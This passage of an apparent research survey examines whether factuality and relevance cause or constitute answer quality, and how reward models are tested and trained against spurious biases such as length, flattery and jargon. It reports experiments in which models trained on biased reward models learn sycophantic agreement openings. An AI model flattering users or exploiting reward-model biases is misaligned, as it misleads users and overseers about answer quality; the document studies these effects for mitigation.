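| None | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.28 |
| Set F to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Set Q to 0.72 | no solution | | | |
| Disconnect F, set Q to 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Disconnect R, set Q to 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Disconnect both, set Q to 0.72 | 0.72 to 1.0 | 0.72 to 1.0 | 0.72 | 0 to 0.28 |

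Our choice of which variable to disconnect specifies how the editor improves the draft. To represent an ambiguous manipulation, we disconnect both, which leaves the method unspecified. Some instructions are still impossible to carry out. For example, if we disconnect only R and set Q to 0.8, R would have to be 1.11. Since R can't exceed 1, removing filler can't raise this draft's quality above 0.72.

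Beckers and colleagues also give a complete set of logical rules for finite models of this kind. Under one rule, a result is certain after we disconnect a variable only if it would hold whatever value we set the variable to. If we disconnect both F and R and set Q to 0.72, we can be certain that at least 72% of the claims are true, but not that the reader is less likely to be misled than before.

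A constraint does not show which of its variables are more basic. Another of the paper's examples describes a point both by its horizontal and vertical position and by its distance and angle from the origin. The point can reach a new horizontal position by sliding sideways, moving along the line that joins it to the origin, or rotating around the origin. Each pair of coordinates determines the other, and neither is more basic. Likewise, the constraint Q = F × R does not express that quality consists in factuality and relevance rather than the reverse.

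In this model, if someone set F to 0.9, Q would be 0.72. But Q changes because of the constraint, and Beckers and colleagues class the relation between a whole and its parts as non-causal. Their method therefore lets a modeller reason about factuality and quality together without saying that one causes the other. The modeller still has to decide which relations are definitions before building the model.

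### Translating between two levels

Causal abstraction keeps the parts and the whole in separate models and uses the definition to translate between them. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) sets out conditions under which a detailed model and a simpler one can describe the same system. For instance, a physicist can describe a gas by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure.

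The main condition is that intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. For the gas, we could calculate how heating affects every molecule and then work out the new temperature and pressure. Or we could describe the heating in terms of temperature from the start and use the simpler model. If both methods always give the same result, we can use the simpler model without checking the molecules.

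In symbols, let τ be the function that translates states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one, and let ω translate the interventions. For every permitted intervention i,

τ(P_detailed after i) = P_simple after ω(i)

where P is the probability distribution of the variables. Every intervention in the simpler model must also correspond to at least one in the detailed model.

Total cholesterol fails the main condition because two diets with opposite effects on the heart can translate into the same intervention on the total. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that models of heart disease have to consider LDL and HDL separately. They suggest that ambiguous manipulations arise from failed translations of this kind.

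Suppose the detailed model contains F, R and the reader's chance of being misled, while the simpler one contains only Q and that chance. Suppose also that each edit sets both F and R. Setting F to 0.9 and R to 0.8 translates into setting Q to 0.72, and so does setting F to 0.72 and R to 1.0. The detailed model gives a chance of 0.10 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, but the simpler model must give the same chance in both. Quality is therefore not an adequate summary of these edits for predicting whether readers are misled.

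The result depends on which edits are allowed. If the editor only corrects facts, R stays at 0.8 and the chance of being misled is 1 − Q/0.8, which is 0.28 at a quality of 0.576 and 0.10 at a quality of 0.72. If the editor only replaces filler, the chance stays at 0.28 whatever the quality. The two routes always agree in both cases. Higher quality therefore lowers the chance of being misled only in the office that corrects facts, although both offices use the same definition of quality.

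Rubenstein and colleagues also require the translation to preserve how interventions combine, which is harder to satisfy. Suppose the editor corrects claims until F = 0.9 and then replaces the filler. In the detailed model, the second edit adds to the first. In the simpler model, the first edit sets Q to 0.72 and the two together set it to 0.9, so the second edit overrides the first. The translation is therefore not exact if the editor can make these edits both separately and together, even when the outcome depends only on quality. Treating every edit as one that sets both F and R avoids the problem.

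Some combined variables meet all the conditions. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in certain linear models, averages can replace the original variables if each cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL have opposite effects, so they don't qualify. Factuality and relevance don't qualify either when the outcome is whether the reader is misled, because relevance has no effect on that.

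Abstraction can support the claim that quality causes something else, such as a rating, but not the claim that factuality causes quality. Factuality and quality belong to different models. The translation between the models connects them, but it is not a causal arrow in either model.

### Constraints that hold by definition

If the permitted edits determine what quality causes, they may also determine the direction of causation. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) defends this kind of view. It begins with the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24, so nobody can change one without changing at least one other. If someone exercises more and works less, it is unclear whether they intervened on exercise or on work. Nor can anyone separate the effect of longer working hours on health from the effect of having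 less time for other activities.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that the usual causal framework has no place for such constraints. They propose to start from a set of elementary actions, the simple changes that people can make to a system, and to define causal direction in terms of these. X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

- it changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or
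- it leaves X alone and changes the relation.

They illustrate this with a hutch of rabbits. The amount eaten per rabbit is, by definition, the total eaten divided by the number of rabbits. When there is plenty of food, adding rabbits raises the total but leaves the amount per rabbit unchanged, while giving the rabbits an appetiser raises both. The amount per rabbit therefore causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits reduces the amount per rabbit but leaves the total unchanged, while providing more food raises both. The total then causes the amount per rabbit, although the definition is the same.

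Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example of a company's revenue has the same form as Q = F × R, since revenue is price times units sold. The claim that selling more units causes more revenue becomes less clear when one farmer trades potatoes for another's eggs. The potatoes are units sold for the first farmer and revenue for the second, so the causal direction would depend on whose accounts we use. They offer no firm answer and think that many everyday causal claims are similarly ambiguous.

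By their definition, factuality (F) can cause quality (Q). Suppose an editor's elementary actions are correcting claims and replacing filler. Correcting claims changes F and preserves the relation Q = 0.8 × F, while replacing filler changes the relation and leaves F the same. The definition requires these two kinds of action.

A different office could reverse the direction of causation. Suppose editors correct each draft until its quality reaches 0.72 and then stop. If R is 0.8, they stop at F = 0.9. If the writers supply drafts with less filler, so that R is 0.9, the editors stop at F = 0.8, and factuality changes while quality stays the same. If the manager raises the required quality to 0.76 and R is still 0.8, the editors continue to F = 0.95. Quality and factuality then rise together, and quality counts as the cause of factuality.

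Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that whether an action is an intervention on a particular variable depends on what other actions are available, though they admit this may be worrying. Their account describes how a process responds to the changes people can make, which is useful to whoever runs the process. But the two offices use the same definition of quality even though the causal direction differs between them, so we can't learn from that direction what quality consists in. Someone can consistently say that factuality causes quality in this sense and that it is also part of quality.

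### When a model of quality makes testable predictions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) raises the more general problem that a causal model makes no testable predictions about actions until we say which actions count as which interventions. An intervention is an operation in a mathematical model, while an action is something people do in the world.

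A dialogue illustrates the problem. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts what Omar will observe if he intervenes on B. Omar does something that changes B but gets a different result, and Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts an attempt as an intervention on B alone only if the result matches her prediction, so no result could count against her belief, even if B causes A.

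Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-looking requirements for matching actions to interventions together lead to Sofia's policy for every action that makes a difference. Any model that fits the undisturbed data then passes every experiment. The first requirement is that an action counts as an intervention if it has exactly the effects the model predicts for that intervention. The second is that a single action should not count as two interventions with different predicted effects. The third is that the match should not depend on which further interventions the modeller considers, and the fourth is that an intervention should not create new dependencies between variables.

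Total cholesterol shows how the policy could protect a bad model. In their version, a rise of 1 in LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2, and a rise of 1 in HDL lowers it by 1. In the undisturbed data, people whose total is 1 higher have scores 0.5 higher on average, so a researcher might predict that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. But a diet that raises only LDL by 1 raises the score by 2. The researcher could reply that this diet did not change total cholesterol alone, and accept only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally, which always give the predicted 0.5.

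To avoid this, a modeller must give up at least one of the requirements. One option is to count any action that gives total cholesterol the intended distribution as an intervention on it, whatever happens to the score. The LDL diet then refutes the model. Jørgensen and colleagues show that reversing the arrow doesn't help, so under this rule no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease gives correct predictions.

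Another option is to count only the simplest action that achieves the change. If researchers want to know how a week of smoking affects the heart, they should exclude participants who take up hard exercise at the same time. But this option requires a measure of simplicity from outside the causal model.

Jørgensen and colleagues define a set of variables as a causal representation relative to a rule for matching actions to interventions and a list of interventions. The set qualifies if some causal model of the variables correctly predicts the effects of every action that the rule matches to an intervention on the list. A developer who says that better answers mislead fewer readers should therefore specify in advance which edits count as making an answer better. Otherwise, if replacing filler doesn't help readers, the developer can always reply that the edit didn't really change the answer's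 quality.

They see the same need in research on language models. Developers might try to increase a model's honesty through RLHF or through constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. Researchers share no intuition about whether these are the same intervention. A causal theory of honesty would have to cover, for example, how the training may affect the model's other attributes.

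Causal abstraction only moves this difficulty down a level. We may know that setting F to 1.0 and leaving R at 0.8 translates into setting Q to 0.8, but we still have to know what counts as setting F to 1.0. If an answer about a train makes ten claims and only the departure time is wrong, an editor can correct the time or delete it. Either way, every remaining claim is true, but only the correction tells the traveller when to leave. Describing the edit at an even lower level would raise the same question again. Jørgensen and colleagues regard artificial neural networks as an exception, because it is clear what setting an artificial neuron's activation means.

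Their approach is also more permissive than exact translation in one respect. They describe an outcome that depends only on the sum of two variables, where people can change either variable or both. A model that uses only the sum correctly predicts the effect of every such change, although it fails a standard definition of abstraction. By the same reasoning, if raters respond only to quality, a model with quality as the only cause of ratings would be acceptable, even if editors could correct claims and replace filler separately.

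### The dispute over race and sex as causes

The closest dispute in machine learning is about discrimination. Many methods for testing whether an algorithm is fair use a causal graph in which race or sex is a variable with arrows to other features of a person's life. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in their 2020 paper *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that such graphs misdescribe what sex is.

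In the graphs, a person's sex is a trait that exists independently of the social facts it causes. The graphs also require modularity, meaning that we could change the relation between sex and any of its effects without changing what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the supposed effects are constitutive features of sex as a social status. For example, a graph might have an arrow from being a woman to being expected to look after children. If that expectation is part of what being a woman means in a society, removing it would change the status itself, not just one of its effects.

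Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recommend diagrams of constitutive relations instead of causal ones. These diagrams focus on a different counterfactual, namely how a group's social meaning would change if its features were different.

Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard agree that causal and constitutive relations are different but want to keep the claim that race can cause worse treatment. Their 2025 paper, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, treats race as a high-level variable and the features that constitute it as low-level variables. An alignment maps combinations of these features to values of race. Because race and its constituents are at different levels, the causal model of race and treatment can still be modular.

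They concede that choosing the alignment requires normative judgement as well as empirical evidence. Suppose an employer rejects applicants with a hairstyle that is common in one racial group. If the alignment includes hairstyle among the constituents of race, the employer may be treating applicants worse because of their race. If the alignment leaves it out, the employer is responding to something merely correlated with race. The mathematics of abstraction doesn't determine which alignment is right, but people who use it have to state which one they are using.

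An arrow from factuality to quality may also present a constitutive relation as a causal one, and putting the two variables at different levels avoids this mistake. The formula for quality serves as the alignment, and choosing it also requires a judgement about what matters. Multiplying F and R makes the two edited drafts equally good, at 0.72. Averaging F and R would give 0.85 to the draft with corrected claims and 0.86 to the draft without filler, making the second slightly better even though it has more false claims.

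Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's worry about changes of meaning applies less well to the quality of AI responses. In their view, changing the constitutive features of a sex can change what it is to be of that sex. But correcting an answer's claims changes how good the answer is without changing the definition of quality.

The dispute about discrimination differs from the one about quality mainly in which end of the causal arrow is constituted. In the discrimination dispute, race or sex is both the constituted thing and the supposed cause. The supposed effect that matters most, such as an employer's decision, is a separate event, so abstraction can preserve the claim that race caused it. In "factuality causes quality", the constituted thing is the supposed effect. Abstraction offers no similar defence of this claim, because quality is not a separate event from factuality. For suitable raters and edits,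 it can preserve the claim that "quality causes higher ratings", which is the counterpart of "race causes worse treatment".

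## Can one attribute of a text be changed alone?

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours long answers might try to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then see whether the score rises. Usually something else changes too, sometimes because the rewriter is imperfect. For example, a language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its spelling. But some attributes overlap by definition, so even a perfect rewriter can't change one of them without changing another.

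### Sixty more words

In the worked example, padding the short answer from 100 to 160 words lowered R from 0.8 to 0.5, because the number of relevant words stayed at 80. Keeping R at 0.8 at 160 words would take 48 more relevant words, which would add new content to the answer.

An answer's length (L) and the share of its words that are relevant (R) can vary independently. But the number of relevant words is R × L by definition, so making an answer longer must also change R, the number of relevant words, or both.

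The editor must therefore choose what to hold fixed, and each choice is a different edit with its own effect on the rating. Padding raises the short answer's rating by only 0.03, because the fall in R cancels most of what the extra length adds. Lengthening the answer while keeping R at 0.8 raises the rating by 0.30.

A rewriter that lengthens an answer and also corrects its spelling makes a fat-handed intervention, because it makes two changes that could have happened separately. Adding 60 words of filler, by contrast, is a single change that both lengthens the answer and lowers its share of relevant words.

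### Conciseness as a causal attribute

Srivastava and colleagues treat length as spurious, but Crome's oracle listed conciseness as a causal attribute for the question about global warming. Conciseness is close to what R measures, and if the content stays the same, an answer can become more concise only by becoming shorter. Pairs that train a reward model to score concise answers higher may therefore also train it to score short ones higher. A reward model could penalise wasted words and otherwise ignore length, but to teach it the difference, some pairs would have to vary length while conciseness stayed the same, and the longer answers in those pairs would need new content.

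The oracle is instructed to give attributes that are "independent of each other", but its answers for this question show how hard that is. It lists omitting essential details as increasing conciseness, and omitting crucial details as decreasing completeness.

The rewrites also overlap. To make the rejected answer more accurate, the oracle added a sentence about greenhouse gases trapping heat. It added a similar sentence to make the answer more complete, and that same sentence to make it clearer. All three rewrites passed the check that only the target attribute had changed, even though explaining how the gases warm the planet makes this answer both clearer and more complete.

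Of the ten rewrites for this question, only the conciseness upgrade failed the check. The check gives no reasons, but the rewrite had dropped the table's header row, and the oracle counts column headers as part of good format.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute can also change some spurious ones, and that separating them is very hard. This is one reason they use ties under unrelated queries. They also checked whether the rewriting had introduced a length bias, and found that the differences in length between the better and worse answers clustered more tightly around zero in the rewritten pairs than in the original ones. This is reassuring about the dataset as a whole but is weaker evidence about single attributes, because shorter answers that win on conciseness could offset longer ones that win on completeness.

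### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a reward model's score changes, on average, when a response gains an attribute and everything else stays the same. Comparing responses that have the attribute with others that lack it can mislead, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Comparing each response with a rewritten version is better, but the result includes the rewriter's side effects. To correct for these, RATE has a language model rewrite each response twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it, and compares the two rewrites.

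One test used film reviews to measure whether starting with a vowel affects a review's score, which it should not. The researchers added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite started with a vowel again, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

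To see why this works, suppose that the attribute adds *a* to the score and correct spelling adds *c*. Relative to a misspelled response without the attribute, the scores are:

- original: *a*
- first rewrite: *c*
- second rewrite: *a* + *c*

The original's score minus the first rewrite's is *a* − *c*, but the second rewrite's score minus the first's is *a*. The proof assumes that the side effects are the same on average in both directions, and that their contribution to the score adds to that of the attribute.

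RATE also worked when the researchers used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. They changed the mix of reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones short. RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero throughout, while the simple comparison between long and short reviews changed greatly.

On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the supposed length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from their length experiment on ELI5, a question-answering dataset. Most of the scores lie between 0.08 and 0.17. When the original was compared with the first rewrite, the longer version scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites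 were compared, the longer version scored higher in five cases, and the average difference was only 0.002.

Causal language fits these experiments well. The reward model computes its score from a finished text, and a different reward model could give the same text a different score. The score is therefore distinct from the text's attributes in a way that quality is not. We can also test whether length raises the score without deciding what makes an answer good.

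### What the second rewrite leaves in place

In the length experiments, the rewriter was told to make the answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else", which no rewriter can do. Rewriting twice doesn't solve this, because if the rewriter pads an answer and then removes the padding, only the longer version has the lower share of relevant words, and that difference does not cancel. In the worked example, RATE's estimate would be 0.03 if the rewriter padded the answer and 0.30 if it added relevant words in proportion, regardless of how many typos it corrected.

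A small estimate could therefore mean either that length doesn't affect the reward model's score or that the model rewards length and penalizes padding. One of the printed examples explains why it feels good to shake your limbs after stretching. The original scored 0.113, a wordier version scored 0.127, and a shortened version of the wordier one scored 0.138. The wordier version says much the same as the shortened one, so its lower score could be a penalty for length or for wasted words.

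### The effect of "helpfulness"

The difficulty is greater for helpfulness, which overlaps with quality. Reber and colleagues say that the two versions should have the same writing style, sentiment and topic, among other things. But an answer is helpful because of attributes such as accuracy, relevance and completeness, so its helpfulness can't change if all of those stay the same.

In practice, the rewriter changes other attributes too. One user asked for a numbered list of hit songs from the early 2000s. The original answer listed five songs and scored 0.102. The unhelpful rewrite was just "Here are some songs from the 2000s" and scored 0.059. The second rewrite, meant to be helpful again, added a friendly opening but no songs, and scored 0.068. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate for this answer is 0.009, while comparing the original with the unhelpful rewrite gives 0.043.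 In this case the comparison with the original is more informative, because the missing songs made the answer helpful.

The same thing happens in some of the eight helpfulness examples in the paper's table. The average effect is 0.033 between the originals and the first rewrites, but 0.004 between the two rewrites. In three cases the supposedly helpful second rewrite scored lower than the unhelpful one. A rewriter can easily delete facts but may be unable to restore them, so the side effects differ between the two directions, contrary to RATE's first assumption. RATE partly removed the helpfulness here, whereas the length estimates shrank in much the same way probably because it had removed side effects.

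A better rewriter would put the songs back, but it would still have to choose how to make an answer more helpful. Suppose it edits the short answer, which is then rated by the careless rater, who believes every claim. Correcting the false claims raises quality from 0.72 to 0.80 but doesn't change the rating. Replacing half of the filler with relevant words instead raises quality to 0.81 and the rating by 0.10. Both edits improve quality by about the same amount, so the measured effect of helpfulness on the rating depends on which edit the rewriter makes.

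Reber and colleagues recognise much of this, noting that the wording of the instruction changes which attribute the rewriter modifies and that judging the rewrites is ultimately subjective. With a good rewriter, the estimate for helpfulness would show how much the score changes when an answer is improved by the rewriter's standards. That is a real causal effect and worth knowing, since a reward model is poor if its scores don't rise when answers improve. But it tests the reward model's overall accuracy rather than its sensitivity to a single attribute.

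### Asking people about the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to test reward models and AI judges for five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In their example for length, other attributes again change too. A 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, but it also becomes more specific and more technical, with mentions of jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol.

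Vagueness is also tied to length. The study defines it as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. To make a vague answer specific without changing its length, a rewriter has to cover fewer points in more depth, which again requires new content.

The reward models preferred the more verbose answer in 60.1% of cases and the more structured one in 89.5%. Those figures alone don't show a fault, because the preferred answers may have been better. People in the study also judged 100 pairs for each bias, with three judgements per pair. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases for structure, since people liked lists too, but in more than half for vagueness and jargon.

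People and models judged the same pairs in this comparison, so a disagreement between them is informative no matter how many attributes the rewriter changed. It is harder to tell which attribute they disagree about. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to automate the search for that attribute. It trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences, with feedback from counterfactual tests, and uses the explanations to find biases.

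### Deciding what stays fixed

Researchers who study how texts affect readers face the same problem. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes an attribute's isolated effect from its natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with the attribute. It estimates natural effects because isolated ones can be hard to interpret, such as the effect of optimism without the positive emotion that nearly always accompanies it.

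*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) tries to estimate the effect of the attribute alone. It compares texts with and without the attribute while giving the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups. This works only if the attribute could be either present or absent, whatever the rest of the text is like. Length fails this condition if "the rest" includes both the number and the share of relevant words, because together they determine the length. For example, an answer with 80 relevant words and a relevant share of R = 0.8 must have exactly 100 words, so no dataset can include a 160-word answer with the same two values.

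Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, rule out such cases by requiring that the feature under study neither determine the other relevant features nor be determined by them. One of their examples, night in photographs of protests, meets this requirement. People perceive more violence in photographs of protests at night, but night scenes also tend to contain more fire, smoke and police. Adjusting for other features of the image cut the estimated effect of night by more than half. This adjustment makes sense because one can change a picture from night to day without changing the violence in it.

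When a feature can't be changed alone, *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) recommends defining the treatment to include everything that must change with it. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) warns that changing one feature while holding the others fixed is different from assigning a label, which may change other attributes too. An instruction to make an answer "longer" is more like assigning a label. A developer could replace it with two instructions, one to add only irrelevant words and one to add words while keeping the share of relevant words the same.

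## What invariance-based reward learning needs from the distinction

A reward model would have no bias towards long answers if changing an answer's length never changed its score. Several training methods are designed to produce this property, called counterfactual invariance. Invariance makes sense for an attribute unrelated to quality. But length is tied by definition to relevance, so a reward model whose scores are unaffected by any change in length may also fail to reflect some changes in quality.

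### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the property its formal definition. They started from a common kind of test, in which researchers alter a detail that should not matter and check whether a model's output changes. For example, replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review should not change a model's verdict on whether the review is positive. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if, for all values z and z′,

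f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. Wang and colleagues apply the definition to reward models:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

Here T is the prompt and response together, and r is the score. If Z is length, a response must get the same score at 100 words as it would at 160.

Veitch and colleagues divide a text into the part that Z does not influence, the part that does not influence the label, and the part that Z influences and that influences the label. Suppose Z is a reviewer's sentiment and the label is the number of readers who found the review helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which more readers find helpful. That detail belongs to the third part. Veitch and colleagues point out that an invariant predictor must ignore this part even when the information would be useful in every setting.

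The definition does not determine which variables a predictor should ignore. Veitch and colleagues let each analyst judge which associations are spurious for a particular use. Similarly, Wang and colleagues say their method lets a reward model learn true causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true.

### Invariant prediction across settings

An older line of research looks for relations that hold across different settings. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical method for finding causes. The distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes should stay the same when someone interferes with other variables, but not when they interfere with the target itself. The method uses data from several settings and keeps the sets of predictors whose relation to the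 target is the same in every setting.

Peters and colleagues illustrate it with data from experiments that disabled genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells. But the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, so YPL273W is a plausible cause. They trace the underlying idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 called an equation autonomous if it still held when the other equations in a model changed.

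Counterfactual invariance concerns changes to a single text, whereas invariant prediction compares whole settings. A developer can therefore train for counterfactual invariance with data from only one setting.

### Independence as a substitute

To train for invariance directly, a developer would need versions of each response at several lengths. Wang and colleagues consider these too hard to create, so they use a statistical consequence of invariance instead. In their graph, an invariant reward model can use only the part of the prompt and response that length does not influence. They assume that part is statistically independent of length, so an invariant model's scores must be too.

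Independence is necessary for invariance under these assumptions, but it is not sufficient. Suppose a reward model scores long answers 1 and short answers 0 on half of all prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. Long and short answers then have the same distribution of scores, but changing the length of any answer changes its score. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses an example with this structure and proves that no set of independences limits how often the output would change if Z changed.

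In practice the substitute often helps. Veitch and colleagues inserted an artificial signal into product reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", then tested whether reversing the signal changed a model's predictions. With the right independence penalty, only 1.4% of predictions changed.

The right penalty depends on how the data arose. If the label comes first and the text expresses it, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the predictions should be independent of Z among texts with the same label. If readers produce the label in response to the text, the predictions should often be independent of Z across the whole dataset. With the wrong penalty, at least 2.8% of the predictions in the artificial experiment changed. On real reviews, the wrong penalty made one set of models more sensitive to changes in sentiment than they were with no penalty.

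### The penalty and its results

Wang and colleagues measure dependence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two groups of scores, the MMD is the largest difference between the groups in the average of any function from a large class of smooth functions. Comparing only the average scores would miss some differences. For example, the scores 0 and 1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but the squares of the first pair average 0.5 and those of the second average 0.25. The MMD is zero when the two distributions are identical.

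Because length has many possible values, they sort responses into 10, 20 or 30 bins by length and add up the MMD for every pair of bins. The total loss is

Σ −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

The first sum is the usual penalty for preference pairs, and λ sets the weight of the independence penalty. The bins contain all responses in an unconditional version, while a conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

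One experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. In each prompt, a user asked a question, suggested an answer and admitted to being unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected response with 20%. Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3 8B model against each type of reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. That share was 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

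The user's suggestion in these prompts was correct, so the phrase was true. A response could leave it out and be no worse, as long as it still gave the right answer. Invariance to agreement itself would be different, because a response that agrees with a correct user is more factual than one that disagrees.

For length, they trained 60 models with the penalty and compared them with 56 trained on an ordinary reward model, most with a simple deduction for length. The models trained with the penalty achieved better combinations of length and win rate against the starting model. Reward models with a stronger penalty also ranked shorter responses higher. The penalty therefore weakened the preference for length, but a fully invariant reward model would not generally prefer short responses either.

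The conditional penalty did not always work better. In a test on film reviews, the training data linked positive reviews to a topic such as music or acting. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias most, but it lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, accuracy was at least 94% with either penalty.

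### Separating causal from non-causal factors

Wang and colleagues' penalty requires a developer to name the spurious attribute in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents a method, CausalRM, that is meant to avoid this requirement. It splits a language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Another component learns to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, which discourages the method from discarding information.

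CausalRM predicted preferences slightly better than the ordinary reward model, with 85.6% accuracy against 83.0% on new mathematical datasets and 62.3% against 59.7% on new dialogue datasets. When the mathematical solutions were grouped by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03. In another test, most of the chosen responses in training began with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", but few of the rejected ones did. Accuracy on dialogue fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 points for the ordinary model.

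These results are encouraging, but the training objective does not fully explain them. The objective identifies the causal part as whatever is sufficient to predict people's preferences. The rater in the worked example adds 0.005 points per word, so length would belong in the causal part. That is correct if the aim is to find the causes of ratings, but not if it is to find what makes an answer good, and the preference labels alone give CausalRM no basis for excluding length.

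### Invariance to who is asking

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a language model's responses instead of a reward model's scores. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. When the difference is irrelevant to the request, the two responses should give the same advice in the same tone, even if names and pronouns differ.

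The reward model itself was not invariant. It scored identical responses about 0.24 points higher, on average, when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, or a man instead of a woman. A constant difference does no harm in GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored a response slightly higher when it was paired with the prompt the language model had written it for. Training could therefore teach the language model to tailor its answers to each group, and ordinary GRPO did increase the differences between groups.

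One remedy swaps words such as "she" and "he" in the responses to one version of a prompt, so that they fit the other version. The reward model then scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, and training penalises any gap between the two average scores. This remedy gave the best results when AI judges rated the responses, with little loss of general helpfulness. But none of the remedies stopped the differences from growing during training.

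Demir and colleagues require invariance only for the 1,737 pairs they label invariant. They label another 379 dependent, because a good answer has to use the information, and 466 agnostic, because either approach is acceptable. A request for notable female filmmakers is dependent because being about women is part of what makes an answer relevant. A model that gave the same list when asked for male filmmakers would fail at least one of the two users.

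### The case that nothing depends on the distinction

A developer may be able to use these methods without deciding whether factuality causes quality or is part of it. As with Crome, relabelling an arrow in Wang and colleagues' graph as definitional would not change the data or the loss, so training would produce the same reward model.

Invariant prediction offers some support for this view. Peters and colleagues deliberately leave the word "causality" out of their main assumption, and their statistical guarantees cover any set of predictors that satisfies that assumption, whether or not those predictors are causes.

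The argument is correct about a loss that someone has already written down. But before writing the loss, a developer must decide which attribute the score should ignore, whose ratings to use and which responses to compare. These decisions can depend on whether the true reward is a rating or a defined quality, and on which attributes the definition includes.

### A hypothesis about ratings or a stipulation about quality

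Srivastava and colleagues assume that the spurious attributes add no information about the true reward once the query and the causal attributes are known. In the worked example, this assumption holds for quality but not for ratings. The claim about ratings also differs in kind from the claim about quality, because it is a hypothesis that researchers can test by asking people to rate answers that have the same factuality and relevance but different lengths.

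No rating could refute the claim about quality, because it follows from the definition. The same experiment would measure the rater's bias instead.

The two readings call for opposite changes to training. A developer who wants to predict ratings should let the reward model use length, which helps predict them, but one who wants to measure quality as defined should remove length's influence. Lengthening the short answer to 160 words adds 0.30 points even though F and R stay the same.

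A stipulated definition of quality can still be a bad one. The longer answer has 128 relevant words and the short one has 80, so raters may prefer the longer answer because it tells them more. In that case, it is better to add completeness to the definition than to correct the raters. Researchers could look for evidence by asking raters for their reasons or by checking whether readers of the longer answer do better at their tasks. This evidence would help show whether the definition captures what the developer cares about, which is a separate question from whether length affects ratings.

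### Raters with different standards

Crome's graph also assumes that the relation between the causal attributes and the true reward would stay the same with a different labeller. Comparing raters can help separate stable influences on ratings from unstable ones, such as a bias towards length that varies between raters.

Peters and colleagues rule out interventions on the target. When the target is a rating, changing the rater can amount to such an intervention, because each rater turns answers into ratings differently. A relation that changes between raters may therefore have changed because it isn't causal, or only because the raters judge differently.

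The careless rater from the worked example accepts F × R as the standard but believes every claim. A relaxed rater might notice every mistake but think that truth doesn't matter for this kind of answer, and so judge quality by relevance alone. If both favour length as before, their ratings are always the same. Both give the short, padded and corrected answers 1.30 each.

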